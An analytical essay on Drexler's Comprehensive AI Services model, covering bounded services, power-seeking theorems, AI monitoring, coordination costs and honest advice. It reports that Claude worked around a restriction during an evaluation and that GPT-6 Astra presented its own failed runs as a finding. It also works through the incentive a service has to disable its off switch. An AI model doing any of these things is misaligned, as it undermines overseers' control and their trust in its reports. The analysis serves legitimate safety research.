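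## Bounded services and the argument against power-seeking (2019)

Overseeing an AI system is easier if the system has little to gain by misbehaving. Drexler argues that most services would have nothing to gain, however capable. The agent Bostrom describes acquires computers and stops people from switching it off because both help it achieve a long-term goal. A service that translates a letter has no such goal, so power would be of no use to it.

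The strength of this argument depends on the limits that bound a service, and Drexler thinks ordinary engineering already sets them. Software for self-driving cars drives particular cars, usually on particular streets. A future system for studying cancer would run experiments in particular laboratories, and a different system would write up the results.

### Limits on time, information and resources

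An episodic system starts every job from the same state and keeps nothing when the job ends. Fixed weights do not guarantee this, because the system may keep external notes of the kind that worried Shah. But Drexler argues that developers can stop information from carrying over between jobs, because memory is a separate physical part of a digital system.

Developers can also limit what a system knows. Information missing from everything the system receives, in training and in use, will also be missing from its outputs. Drexler grants that this limit is fuzzy, because a system can infer things that nobody told it. But inference is limited, and a system that knew physics but no language could not work out the text of a Wikipedia article. The limit on knowledge also holds for groups of services, because a component cannot pass on information it never had, even in a code that people cannot read.

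Any commercial product has limited time and computing power because clients want results soon and at a reasonable price. Drexler concludes that a service called by other programs might perform some unknown tasks along the way, but not tasks that both take a lot of resources and are irrelevant to what the client wants. This does not rule out irrelevant tasks that take few resources.

All of these controls work at a system's boundaries, which matters because Drexler expects the inner workings of neural networks to stay opaque. To make more of a system's activity visible from outside, he suggests training it alongside good external tools, such as a physics simulator. Training then puts little pressure on the system to develop the same ability internally, and developers can log each call to the tool. The pattern of calls may reveal what a job is about, which Drexler calls a kind of "mind reading".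 A system that organizes food production would normally call on services for preparing and delivering food. If it also called on services for synthesizing nerve poisons, a monitor could raise an alarm.

Developers can also partly inspect a network by training a second network to extract a particular kind of information from the first one's internal numbers. If the second network fails, the information is probably absent. Drexler limits this test to networks that are not "adversarially opaque". Adversarially opaque networks encode information in a way that defeats inspection, and they are the ones developers would most want to catch.

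### Optimization as a constraint

Safety researchers often treat "optimization power", the ability to find solutions that score extremely well on some measure, as dangerous because a more powerful search is more likely to find a strange and harmful solution. Drexler argues that for a bounded task, stronger optimization can make a system safer, because it removes whatever the task does not require. He writes that just as a racing car has no room for a busload of people, an efficient translation system will never plan a route for a vehicle.

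The effect depends on what the training objective charges for. In simplified form, Drexler's proposal is to score candidate systems like this:

score = value of the result − *a* × computing used − *b* × side effects

The numbers *a* and *b* are prices that the developers choose, and they need not match the market cost of computing. A developer could set *a* much higher to eliminate planning and modelling unrelated to the task. Harmful plans usually take extra computation, for example to predict how the operators will react, so a system with no spare capacity is less likely to form one.

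Suppose two translation systems produce equally good work, worth 100 points. One uses 10 units of computing, and the other uses 14 because it also models how readers will react to the text. If the penalty *a* is 1 point per unit, the first system scores 90 and the second 86, so training favours the first. If modelling readers raises the value of the second system's translations to 106 points, it scores 92 and training favours it instead. The developers could still exclude it by raising *a* above 1.5, but their customers would get worse translations. A penalty on computation therefore removes abilities that contribute nothing to the task but keeps those that add more points than they lose to the penalty, and some of these may be useful for other purposes.

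An objective that covers only a local result gives the system no reason to cause distant effects, but also no reason to avoid them. A system that designs a factory would not aim to poison a river, but it might choose a design that does so if that design is cheaper. If the objective also penalized side effects, stronger optimization would reduce them. Drexler cites work by Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) on AI systems designed to have little impact on the world.

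Someone still has to measure the side effects, and a formula that counted every change in the world would penalize useful work. To measure them, Drexler proposes approval models, which predict whether people would approve of an action or result. Developers could train them on the enormous record of people reacting to what others do, from court judgments to advice columns. An approval model does not predict an action's consequences, so it will not flag a design that would poison a river if nobody foresees the poisoning. It is more useful for flagging plans whose intended results are unacceptable.

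Drexler adds that optimizing a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task. A service that designs translation systems on a given set of machines by a deadline does not have to act in the outside world either.

### Broad knowledge in a narrow task

A safe service need not be an ignorant one. Drexler's main evidence is translation, which stays a bounded task however much the translator knows.

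Google's researchers trained one network to translate between 12 pairs of languages. It had 278 million parameters, the same number as their network for a single pair, and performed reasonably close to the best single-pair versions. The numbers it produced partway through translating clustered together for sentences with the same meaning, whatever the language. Drexler takes this as a sign that the network represented meaning in a form largely independent of any one language. The network only translated, even though it had learned something quite general.

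He also notes that nobody wrote a formal definition of translation to achieve this. The training examples, the scoring method and the limits on computing define the task implicitly. This helps developers, who rarely have a formal definition of what they want, but it also means that the boundaries of the task depend on how training happened to turn out.

This claim is in tension with the claim about optimization. Drexler writes that abilities far from a system's task, such as theorem proving in a vision system, will be "reliably absent". Yet he expects systems that translate chemistry textbooks to benefit from training on mathematics, and he expects developers to divide up knowledge for efficiency rather than to restrict any part. As a task draws on more of human knowledge, fewer abilities are far from it. For a very good translation system, safety would come mostly from the form of the task,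 text in and text out, and from the lack of any goal beyond the text. Drexler leaves open how many other tasks share this form.

### The argument about power

Bostrom claimed that survival, resources and the other convergent instrumental goals help with a wide range of final goals. Drexler agrees but emphasizes that a wide range is still a limited one. Bostrom's own discussion of self-preservation applies to agents whose final goals concern the future. Drexler's argument can be put in four steps:

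1. Resources, survival and greater intelligence are worth pursuing, as means, only if they help to achieve the final goal later on.
2. Pursuing them takes time and effort.
3. A bounded task is over before most of the benefit arrives.
4. A system that pursued them would therefore do its task less efficiently, and developers who select for efficiency would tend to weed it out.

Drexler then uses the orthogonality thesis to support his own argument. If almost any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal, it can serve small goals as well as vast ones. A superintelligent-level translator is as possible as a superintelligent paperclip maker, and intelligence itself would not push the translator towards a larger goal.

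Like Bostrom's thesis, this establishes only what is possible. To show that power-seeking will be rare in practice, Drexler also has to show that people will mostly want bounded tasks. He says that essentially all practical tasks "are (or can be)" bounded in scope and duration. Consulting a user, choosing a system for the job, supplying its resources, checking the quality of its work and upgrading it all have natural endpoints.

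But the two halves of that phrase are very different. Drexler himself describes a system that can read from and write to the internet and is trained by reinforcement learning to maximize the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet that a company's shares will fall and then plant false news or crash a power grid. This task is open-ended, and plenty of people would want it done. They could instead ask a system to run one shop for one month on a fixed budget, but they would have to prefer the bounded task or be forced to accept it.

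A bounded service can also produce a dangerous plan without seeking power itself. In a comment on Shah's summary, Wei Dai, who had read drafts of the report, asked what would happen if someone wanted a plan to cure cancer. Dai saw no reason why being bounded would stop a planning service from proposing a plan that caused human extinction or involved deceiving people who might interfere. A person reviewing the plan could reject it, but Dai was imagining a developer in a hurry who had removed that step and fed the plans straight to machines.

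Shah partly conceded the point, saying that the convergent goals would still be there, but "one level up", in the plan instead of in the service that wrote it. Shah thought this made the problem easier, because people can inspect a plan and can ask for one based on a sensible reading of their request instead of a literal one, but admitted being unable to say exactly why it was easier. These advantages depend on people actually doing these things. The reply also shows that both the planner and whatever carries out the plan need limits.

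### Rationality that demands almost nothing

Another argument for expecting power-seeking agents starts from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which links rational choice to utility functions. The theorem might seem to imply that any very intelligent system will be a utility maximizer of the kind Bostrom described.

Drexler replies that a system can meet these conditions without doing anything that looks like pursuing a goal. A system violates them only if no utility function could explain its choices. A system that never acts can't violate them, and neither can one that values all outcomes equally or one that acts only once. If a system's only act is to choose A over B, a utility function that assigns 1 to A and 0 to B explains all of its behavior.

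Inconsistent preferences show up only across several choices. Suppose an agent will pay a small fee to swap B for A, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap A for C. Someone could repeat these trades until the agent ran out of money. An agent that manages a fund for years has good reason to avoid such cycles, but a translation system that processes one sentence and stops never faces the second swap.

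The theorem therefore does not imply that a highly capable service has any goals in the wider world. The same is true of the other fixed functions Drexler lists, such as predicting the outcome of an action or whether people would approve of that outcome. More knowledge and better reasoning would improve these predictions. Developers could also build these functions into an agent that drives a car. Because such an agent makes a long series of connected choices, the conditions of rationality do restrict its behaviour, but its goal can still be as modest as reaching an address.

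### When a detour pays

Shah qualified the argument about power by saying that a bounded service will not have convergent instrumental goals unless they help with its task before it reaches its limit.

Suppose a service can acquire an extra resource, such as a second computer. Getting it takes 100 steps, during which no other work happens, and afterwards the service works twice as fast. If *W* steps of work remain, then

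time without the resource = *W*

time with the resource = 100 + *W*/2

The second is smaller when *W* is greater than 200.

| Work remaining | Steps without the resource | Steps with the resource | Faster course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 125 | Skip it |
| 200 | 200 | 200 | No difference |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | Acquire it |

A service whose only goal is to finish quickly should skip the resource in the 50-step job, so Drexler's argument holds in that case. The argument fails for the 1,000-step job, where the service should acquire the resource even though the task has a definite end and the service's goal assigns no value to computers.

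The threshold is also not a fixed property of the task. In general, if the resource costs *C* steps and makes the work *k* times faster, it pays when

*W* > *C* × *k* / (*k* − 1)

A more capable service might get the same computer in 10 steps instead of 100. The threshold then drops from 200 steps to 20, and the 50-step job takes 35 steps, including the 10 spent getting the computer, so the detour saves steps there too. Drexler says that the scope of a translator's goal doesn't depend on how much intelligence is applied to it. That is true, but more shortcuts can become worth taking as ability grows, so a task short enough to be safe for one system may not be safe for its successor.

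A deadline can weaken or strengthen a service's reason to acquire the resource. In *T* steps, a service without the resource does *T* steps' worth of work, while a service that stops to acquire it does 2 × (*T* − 100). If the deadline is 200 steps or less, the resource never increases the amount of work done, whatever the size of the job. But if the 1,000-step job has a deadline of 700 steps, the service can finish in time only by acquiring the resource, which reduces the total time to 600 steps. The deadline was meant to restrain the service, but in this case it gives the service a stronger reason to acquire the resource.

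Penalizing resource use helps in this case. If the training objective counts the extra computer as another 500 steps, the 1,000-step job totals 1,000 steps without it and 1,100 with it, and the threshold rises to 1,200. With a small penalty for each step, Bostrom's agent that endlessly recounts its 32 paperclips would also stop once another count was worth less than the penalty.

Self-preservation is harder to rule out by keeping tasks short. Suppose a finished job earns 1 point, each step subtracts 0.001, and there is a 10 percent chance that the operator will stop the service before it finishes. If the service can disable its off switch in 5 steps, doing so subtracts 0.005 points but adds almost 0.1 to its expected score, so it has an incentive to do this even in a 50-step job. The developers can hide the switch, put it out of reach, deduct many points for touching it, or give full marks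 for a job that the operator stops. These measures all limit information, actions or effects, which keeping the job short does not do.

Task length is therefore a good guide only when the detour is long compared with the job. This was true of nearly everything AI did in 2019. Shah wrote that year that all existing techniques produced systems that optimize over a limited period, and that it was unclear how to use them to build any other kind. Later commercial agents, some of which work for hours or days, are closer to the 1,000-step job.

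A service also has less reason to acquire resources if its jobs are kept separate. Suppose it has twenty jobs of 50 steps each, or 1,000 steps in all, and buying a second computer at the start would reduce the total to 600. A service that starts afresh on each job gains nothing from the purchase, because it only has 50 steps to do. If it remembers earlier jobs and is scored on the total, buying the computer improves its score. The company that runs the service also benefits from the lower total, so it will probably buy the computer itself.

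### Tropisms

Drexler accepts that the convergent goals reappear in this way at a higher level. He calls them tropisms, after the movements of plants. A plant grows towards light because its cells respond to local conditions, without any plan.

A company buys a faster computer to serve its clients more cheaply. Developers keep software that is useful and does not break itself, so the software that lasts looks as if it were trying to survive. Security services protect programs from tampering, which resembles Bostrom's goal integrity, but they also let the owner install a replacement. Competition improves AI and hardware through thousands of separate research projects, each with its own goal. Useful systems attract money and machines, and Drexler notes that theft and fraud do too.

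Drexler compares the whole system to the global economy, which already pursues all five of these goals in a diffuse way. An economy has no central planner who could decide to take over, though it may be helpful to speak of its "will". He also thinks it is circular to argue that such a system would turn itself into a single agent to gain power, because only something already an agent would act for that reason.

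This is a fair reply to anyone who infers an agent from a trend. It is much less reassuring about the trend itself, since a fishing fleet can empty a sea even though each boat is only after its own catch. Many connected services might also come to act as one agent without anybody planning it, a separate question that Drexler treats as a real concern.

### What the theorems on power-seeking prove

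The best-known mathematical version of instrumental convergence is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) by Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible. The paper measures the power of a situation by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. A situation that leaves more options open usually has more power in this sense.

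Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have these symmetries. In a toy example, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward can either shut down permanently or enter a corridor that leads to three rooms and stay in any one of them. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four outcomes. The highest reward falls on shutdown in 6 of them and on a room in the other 18, so the best policy avoids shutdown in three quarters of the cases, even though the agent gets no reward for survival itself.

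The result fits Drexler's argument better than one might expect. The agent in the toy case prefers the corridor because it optimises for where it will end up, and the corridor leads to additional rooms. If it optimised only for the reward at its next position, it would compare shutdown with the corridor itself, and shuffled rewards would favour each equally often.

The theorems also have limits when applied to real systems. They cover most of the possible reward functions, but developers don't choose reward functions at random. An objective that penalizes resource use and side effects may well be among the minority for which seeking power is not optimal. The proofs also assume that the agent can see the full state of its environment, and they describe the optimal policy, which training rarely finds. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022)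 extended the result to many non-optimal decision-makers, provided that changing some setting can easily redirect them from one outcome to another. It does not establish which settings a particular training process will produce. A trained system may acquire a goal that its developers never wrote down, and the bounds in the written objective would then not determine its behavior.

### Microsoft's draft code

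Microsoft has recently tried to write down such bounds for general models. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes the company's aim as building systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific", rather than an unlimited entity with a high degree of autonomy. Microsoft AI then released a draft of rules for the company's models, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, on 14 September 2026. The draft is 37 pages long, and Microsoft intends it to guide the development of models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026).

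Several of the clauses correspond closely to limits that Drexler discussed. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes a rule that autonomous work must have an agreed stopping condition, after which the model may not continue or restart without new authorization. A model with access to a computer system should have as few privileges as possible, and should show people any operation with lasting effects before running it. It must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown. Text in files, on websites or in messages from other AI systems has no authority over it by default, so a web page cannot expand the task.

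The draft code's most important clause for the argument about power requires a model to fail at a task if it could succeed only by violating the code in a meaningful way. If the service running the 1,000-step job with a 700-step deadline has no permission to use a second computer, the fastest way to finish is to take the computer anyway. The model should instead stop at step 700 with the job unfinished. Hennis advises companies to warn their support staff that a model that refuses to finish may be working as designed.

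Microsoft was not yet using the draft to train models in September. The draft applies only to the company's own MAI models, not to others that Microsoft hosts, and Hennis notes that its text calls it a "north star" and does not guarantee how models behave today. Some of its terms also require judgement, because a model has to recognize a violation and decide whether it is meaningful before it can choose to fail.

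A deeper difference is that most of Drexler's examples rely on how engineers build the system. A translator without an internet connection cannot send an email, whereas a general model with a connection can send one even if a rule forbids it, so the rule works only if the model obeys. The two approaches can work together, and the code's clause on privileges is a step towards building limits into the system. According to Neely (2026), in *Governance earns its keep when it stops a successful-looking task*, when Anthropic found that Claude sometimes worked around a restriction to complete an evaluation task, it switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could show that its monitoring worked.

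## The dispute over what a general agent would add

Bounds on an AI system are easier to keep if people would gain little by removing them. Drexler thinks that once services are comprehensive, an unbounded general agent would add almost nothing that people need. He was responding to two common reasons for expecting AGI agents anyway. The first was that self-improving AI might turn into such agents by itself, which he answered with his account of research automation. The second was that an AGI agent would be too useful to resist, and he replied that it would offer "no compelling value".

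Drexler argues that people value an AI system for what it does, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient. Scientific curiosity will lead some researchers to build self-directed agents anyway, but he thinks military competition, economic competition and the wish to improve human welfare are stronger forces. In his view, these create demand only for results. No single service needs every ability, and services that build other services can supply new ones as customers ask for them.

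An AGI agent would have to do all the same work, including interpreting requests, building new abilities and choosing which one to use. Drexler writes that putting this work in a box gives only "the illusion of simplicity". Developers would also have to fit everything into one autonomous, self-modifying system, and they would lose some useful checks. Engineers of complicated systems compare rival designs, send them to independent reviewers and hire people to attack them. Separate services can do this for each other. Superintelligent agents with the same knowledge and objectives might be so alike that their reviews of one another would be of little use.

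The argument assumes that services are comprehensive. If a general agent arrives while they still have large gaps, it would be valuable for filling them. The argument also assumes that buyers want services, but a group hoping to overpower its rivals before they could prepare might want something else. For ordinary buyers in a world of comprehensive services, the dispute is about cost, because by Drexler's definition those services can do every task. Many services have to exchange information and combine their results, which a single agent might do more cheaply.

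### Pins, firms and modules

Drexler's evidence that services can compete with a general agent comes largely from human organizations. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described a pin factory where ten workers, each doing a few of the steps, made about 48,000 pins a day. Smith doubted that an untrained person working alone could make twenty. Modern companies divide work much further. Drexler gives the examples of organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations. Different people can learn these fields at the same time because each depends little on the others. He also sees little benefit in merging the daily work of these fields. The manager of a chemical plant has to coordinate all four, but needs only a limited part of what each specialist knows.

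These specialists are all general agents, however. A pin maker, for example, could have learned to farm. The factory shows the benefit of giving general workers narrow jobs, but it doesn't show that the workers should have narrow abilities. People also specialize because a human life is too short to master everything. Drexler says similar considerations apply to machine learning, and in 2019 he found it difficult to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalize across all human knowledge.

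A general agent is easier to imagine now. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He answered "almost", but said it was still well behind in some important areas. That standard leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs. Models still have specialities, but these are slight. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version and scored 164 on software engineering, three points behind Fable 5.1. A customer might prefer one model for proofs and the other for programs, but either could do both.

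Specialization can also arise inside a single network. In the translation system by Shazeer and colleagues, the small component networks all had the same design, but during training they specialized in different aspects of meaning and grammar. Drexler takes this as evidence that specialization helps even in a task that looks indivisible. The result is weaker evidence for separate services, because the developers trained the system as a whole and nobody chose the specialities.

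Ngo accepts modules of this kind but objects to a rule that people must specify, or at least be able to understand, each module's role and how it communicates with the others. Ngo expects systems built under such a rule to perform worse than systems that learn their own internal structure, because people don't know which structures work best. By 2019, training a whole system at once already outperformed more structured methods on fairly simple tasks.

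Modules that programmers can understand let them test or replace one part without knowing how the rest works, and see what passes between the parts. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson traces Drexler's model back to "agoric computing", a 1988 proposal by Drexler and Mark Miller for software made of many small modules, each with its own resources and property rights. Hanson notes that Drexler and his critics seem to agree that the inside of a service is harder to see and control than the interfaces between services. They disagree about how much efficiency developers would give up by having so many interfaces.

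### What coordination costs

Hanson compares this dispute to an older one about companies. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end with a few enormous firms running everything, much as some safety researchers expect a few powerful agents to take over. For Hanson, the question is how "lumpy" tasks are, where a lump is a set of tasks that several suppliers would perform much less efficiently than one. If the lumps are small, each service can have a narrow task and poses little risk of taking over the world. The critics expect at least one lump so broad that people should fear what a service handling it would do with the wrong values.

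Businesses face the same choice when they decide whether to make something or buy it. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because using a market has costs, such as finding a supplier and agreeing on terms. According to Hanson, a firm tends to do better by making something itself when the work must fit closely with the firm's central decisions, or when a useful contract with an outsider is hard to write. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient, so most scholars do not expect unregulated firms to become huge.

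A small calculation shows why close connections matter so much. Suppose a job has ten parts. A general agent needs 10 hours for each part, or 100 hours in all, while specialized services need 8 hours for each, or 80 in all. Wherever two parts have to fit together, the services spend an extra hour explaining their results to each other, and the agent spends none. If each part depends only on the one before it, there are 9 connections and the services need 89 hours. If every part depends on every other, there are 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 connections and the services need 125 hours. Dividing the job saves work when

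number of parts × hours saved per part > number of connections × hours per connection

In the closely connected job, the services come out ahead only if each connection takes less than about 27 minutes.

AI changes both the benefit of specialisation and the burden of coordination. Programs can exchange information much faster than human departments can, which favours services. But if a general model does each part of the work as well and as cheaply as a specialist, specialisation has no benefit to justify any coordination.

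Hanson complains that people who worry about AI tend to treat the history of business and software as irrelevant. They expect one huge unified system, although people have long overestimated how easy it is to create huge firms, and beginning programmers overestimate how easy it is to write large programs without structure. Hanson expects AI systems of much wider scope to need more internal structure than today's systems do.

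That seems likely, but structure inside one system does not make it a set of separate services. The history of firms is also only partly relevant. Large firms are hard to run partly because managers have limited attention and employees have their own aims, and a developer running many copies of one model may have less of either problem. Hanson's practical advice applies regardless. If large suppliers of AI services are dangerous, governments could weaken the incentives that make technology firms large, such as patent pools, the fixed costs of complying with regulation, and taxes that apply to trade between firms but not within them.

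Drexler's largest comparison is to the economy as a whole, which produces things that no person or firm could produce alone. But the people in the economy supply its goals as customers, owners and workers. A set of services would need clients to supply its goals.

### Reasoning across fields

*Comments on CAIS* argues that Drexler faces a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Ngo gives writing those comments as an example of work that is hard to divide. For most of the time, Ngo had to keep in mind and revise an overall impression of Drexler's ideas while drawing on a wide range of background knowledge. Ngo was unsure how one service could hold that understanding while another wrote the essay. People also use much the same mental faculties for most of what they do, and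 if many services need the same faculties, merging them would probably be more efficient.

If the services stay separate, something has to combine them for each new task. Ngo calls this an overseer. It would need broad knowledge of the world and great skill at planning, and it might have to monitor the plan for as long as it ran. Ngo accepts that developers can keep many services bounded, but doubts that they can keep an overseer bounded. An overseer with a goal of its own could use all the other services to pursue that goal.

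Drexler describes a system for engineering design that does some of this work. One layer talks with the client about what to build, and another turns the informal description into technical specifications. The core then proposes, simulates and scores designs, and saves useful ones in a library for later jobs. Drexler points out that human engineers organize design in the same general way. No part has the task of improving itself or steering the world towards some preferred state.

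A service can reason across fields and still be bounded, at least when its product is a document. For example, it might have an hour to read a chemist's report, a budget and a set of engineering drawings and list the conflicts between them. It would need to understand three fields, but it would still have only an hour and no goal beyond producing the list.

Running the resulting project for two years is much harder to bound. Developers could divide the work into monthly jobs, each starting from a written record and ending with a report to a person. But the record could carry a long-term plan from month to month, so somebody would have to check it. Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build the overseer out of bounded services too. If so, Ngo thought, their real disagreement was about how well such an overseer could compete with an undivided one.

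### Curing cancer in parts

Drexler tested his approach on cancer research, an example that AI safety researcher Nate Soares had used to show why broad goals are dangerous. Soares imagined telling a superintelligent system to cure cancer without harming the patient. That instruction would not rule out stealing resources, filling the natural world with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people for experiments.

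Drexler replies that biomedical research consists of many tasks, and he lists its roles and tasks in four areas. He does not name one party that would combine the results, but the roles suggest who would do so in each area.

| Area | Roles and tasks in Drexler's list | Who would join the results |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific research | Developing techniques, carrying out experiments, modelling biological systems | Project managers, who decide what to try next |
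| Research direction | Allocating resources, managing projects, competitors, reviewers | Funders, who choose between proposals |
| Clinical practice | Patients, physicians, health service providers | Physicians and patients, who choose a treatment |
| Oversight | Citizens' groups, regulatory agencies, legislatures | Regulators and legislators, who set conditions or refuse permission |

Even a single new drug or diagnostic test requires separate skills for developing the idea, running experiments and analysing data. Drexler expects AI systems to take over such technical tasks step by step, along with much of the management. He wants strong human oversight of investment, experiments on living subjects and treatment, and he counts it as part of the task because laws and institutional rules already require it. AI could make oversight more effective by describing each proposal's likely consequences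 for people and predicting which points would concern them. No service in this arrangement has the goal of curing cancer, so none has that goal as a reason to kidnap people.

The arrangement depends on the people who join the results. Wei Dai's hurried developer removed them by sending a planning service's output straight to machines. Keeping them takes time. Peter McCluskey, in a review that Hanson quotes, guessed that human checks on the subtasks would delay a cancer cure by hours or perhaps months compared with an AGI agent. He could not think of a realistic case in which delay would give people a strong incentive to use the agent, but he found the cancer example "close enough to be unsettling". Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year, so if a cure worked for everyone at once, a month's delay would lead to about 800,000 deaths, and the pressure to skip the checks would be intense.

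### Gwern's case for agents

Before Drexler's report, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that people will remove themselves from arrangements of this kind. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is a reply to Holden Karnofsky's proposal for "tool AI", which works out an answer and leaves a person to act on it. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to accept or reject.

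Gwern's economic argument relies on Amdahl's law. If a person accounts for half the time a firm's trading program takes to reach a decision, speeding up the rest can at most double the program's speed, and a firm with no such person will beat the one that has one. Customers also prefer results to advice. A driver, for example, would rather be taken to the destination than given good directions.

People may even make the results worse. In "advanced chess", humans and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, the humans mostly picked from moves the program suggested. From about 2007, teams increasingly won by exploiting human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

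Gwern also argues that acting makes a system better at learning. A tool learns from whatever data people give it, while an agent can choose which data to collect and when to stop. Suppose a clinic plans to test four drugs on 100 patients each. It could instead test each drug on 50 patients, drop the two that do worst, and test each of the others on 50 more. This would take 300 patients instead of 400 and still give 100 results for each of the two remaining drugs, though the clinic might drop the best drug early. Finally, Gwern points out that an agent can always confine itself to answering questions, so it should never do worse than a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting does not help.

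Most of this does not count against CAIS. Drexler's services include agents, such as the self-driving car, so he can accept that acting is useful. Choosing data does not require broad goals. A service that ran the drug trial would act throughout, but its task would end with the last patient. Some of Gwern's other examples are narrower still, such as a network that selects which part of an image to focus its computation on. These examples give developers a reason to let systems act, but not to put every ability into one system with its own goals.

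The economic argument, that there will be demand for agents, is harder to answer. It applies directly to cancer research, where Drexler assigns several of the slow steps to people. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book on AI risk, makes the same prediction and says that AI companies are already trying to build agents because users want them.

### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

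Removing people makes economic sense only if the AI can do their part of the job well enough. Epoch AI has tested this on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models by Epoch's standards for employees, where 100 percent meant that the task would be fine to automate. In the October round, Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

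The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on computation so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models being tested. Hong and colleagues removed the task of making a basic chart from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

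Epoch published results for newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's benchmark index, met the employee standard.

These results fit Drexler's expectation that AI will take over well-defined tasks one by one while people combine the outputs. They do not show that a set of services would do better than a general agent, because Epoch gave all the tasks to general models. Poor judgement would be as much of a problem in a service that coordinates other services. GPT-6 Astra's mistake about its failed runs also raises a doubt about Drexler's case for independent review. If one service designs an experiment and another service running on the same model criticizes it, the critic may misread the results in the same way.

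### Tactical and strategic decisions

Even if models overcome these weaknesses and their judgement becomes better than people's, Drexler expects people to keep the most important decisions. He accepts that competition will push them to hand over tactical decisions where a slow response loses, such as guiding a missile or trading shares. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and less clear criteria, and they usually allow more time. An AI system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options for a person to choose from.

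Plans that must be carried out quickly can still be developed slowly. American officials, for example, have revised the country's nuclear strategy over decades, yet it provides for an immediate counterstrike. Drexler adds that a leader in a hurry could pick from a list of good options, and that a strategy approved in advance could allow great flexibility in an emergency. He concludes that senior decision makers will keep their authority unless somebody forces them out.

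Amdahl's law, which Gwern uses against human involvement, supports Drexler here. A person may account for half the delay in a high-speed trade, but a chief executive who takes two days to approve a strategy for the coming year uses only about half a percent of that year.

Ngo's objection is about quality instead. If a chief executive cannot improve on one AI's strategic advice or on another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep one. The separate systems may then merge into one that makes and carries out decisions, possibly with an unbounded goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this scenario would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other accounts of how AI might cause harm.

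In advanced chess, people can become a burden even when they only choose among good options, but they do not have to decide what counts as winning. A company may have to choose between a safe profit and a risky chance of a larger one, or between closing a factory and accepting a loss. An AI system might predict the consequences better than any executive without knowing which outcome the owners would prefer. Drexler's argument is strong for such decisions, but much weaker when the owners have already reduced their preferences to one number, such as the share price.

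People can also formally keep their authority but lose it in practice. Gwern mentions drivers who follow satellite directions without thinking, and signs that the people overseeing American military drones were gradually coming to approve decisions automatically. Tactical decisions can have strategic consequences too, so a firm can get into serious trouble without ever letting a program choose its strategy. Firms that trade at high speed cannot involve many people in their decisions, so when something goes wrong, losses can mount before anyone understands the problem. Gwern thinks this makes the disaster at the trading firm Knight Capital unsurprising.

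### Advice that does not need to persuade

Human control of strategy also depends on honest advice. An AI adviser that wanted a certain outcome could choose its words to make the client agree. Drexler argues that developers can avoid this by changing what they optimize. Suppose they score an adviser by the results that follow:

score = P(client accepts) × value if accepted + P(client refuses) × value if refused

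Suppose an AI adviser scores 100 points if the client follows its plan and nothing otherwise. If it describes the plan honestly, the client has a 50 percent chance of accepting, so the expected score is 50. If it exaggerates the dangers of the alternatives, the chance rises to 90 percent and the expected score to 90, so training favours exaggeration. Drexler proposes scoring the plan only on its value if accepted, which is 100 in both cases, so exaggeration gains nothing. He would also have the adviser offer several options with different costs, benefits and risks, since people often cannot say in advance how they would trade these off.

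The proposal works only if developers measure "value if accepted" by estimating how the plan would work for every client who receives the advice, including those who refuse it. If they average only over clients who accept, the adviser has an incentive to discourage those the plan is less likely to help. Suppose a treatment works for 90 percent of mild cases and 50 percent of severe ones, and patients divide equally between the two. If all accept, the treatment works for 70 percent of them. An adviser that worded its advice to discourage the severe cases would raise that figure to 90 percent without helping anyone.

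Advice can also be dangerous without manipulation. *Tools want to become agents* considers an AI that must find the best plan for reaching some goal with its controller's existing resources, including energy, money and social power. The AI is itself one of those resources and may be the most effective one, so the best plan may be to turn it into an agent. Such a plan could also score highly under Drexler's method, because the score doesn't depend on whether the client is likely to agree.

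Drexler recognizes this kind of limit. His method removes the incentive to distort the client's choice, but he relies on good options and good assessments of them to exclude plans that meet a goal perversely. The assessments can also fail. Stuart Armstrong, whom Gwern cites, notes that a summary may omit the drawback that matters most to people or present a plan in the most attractive light.

Developers may not want honest advisers. Drexler expects that if they measure success by demand, competition will favour appealing advice over helpful advice, just as false news stories often attract the most attention. He thinks that without effective pressure against this, the most popular advisers may be those that manipulate their clients.

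## Reception among alignment researchers and the research it called for (2019 to 2023)

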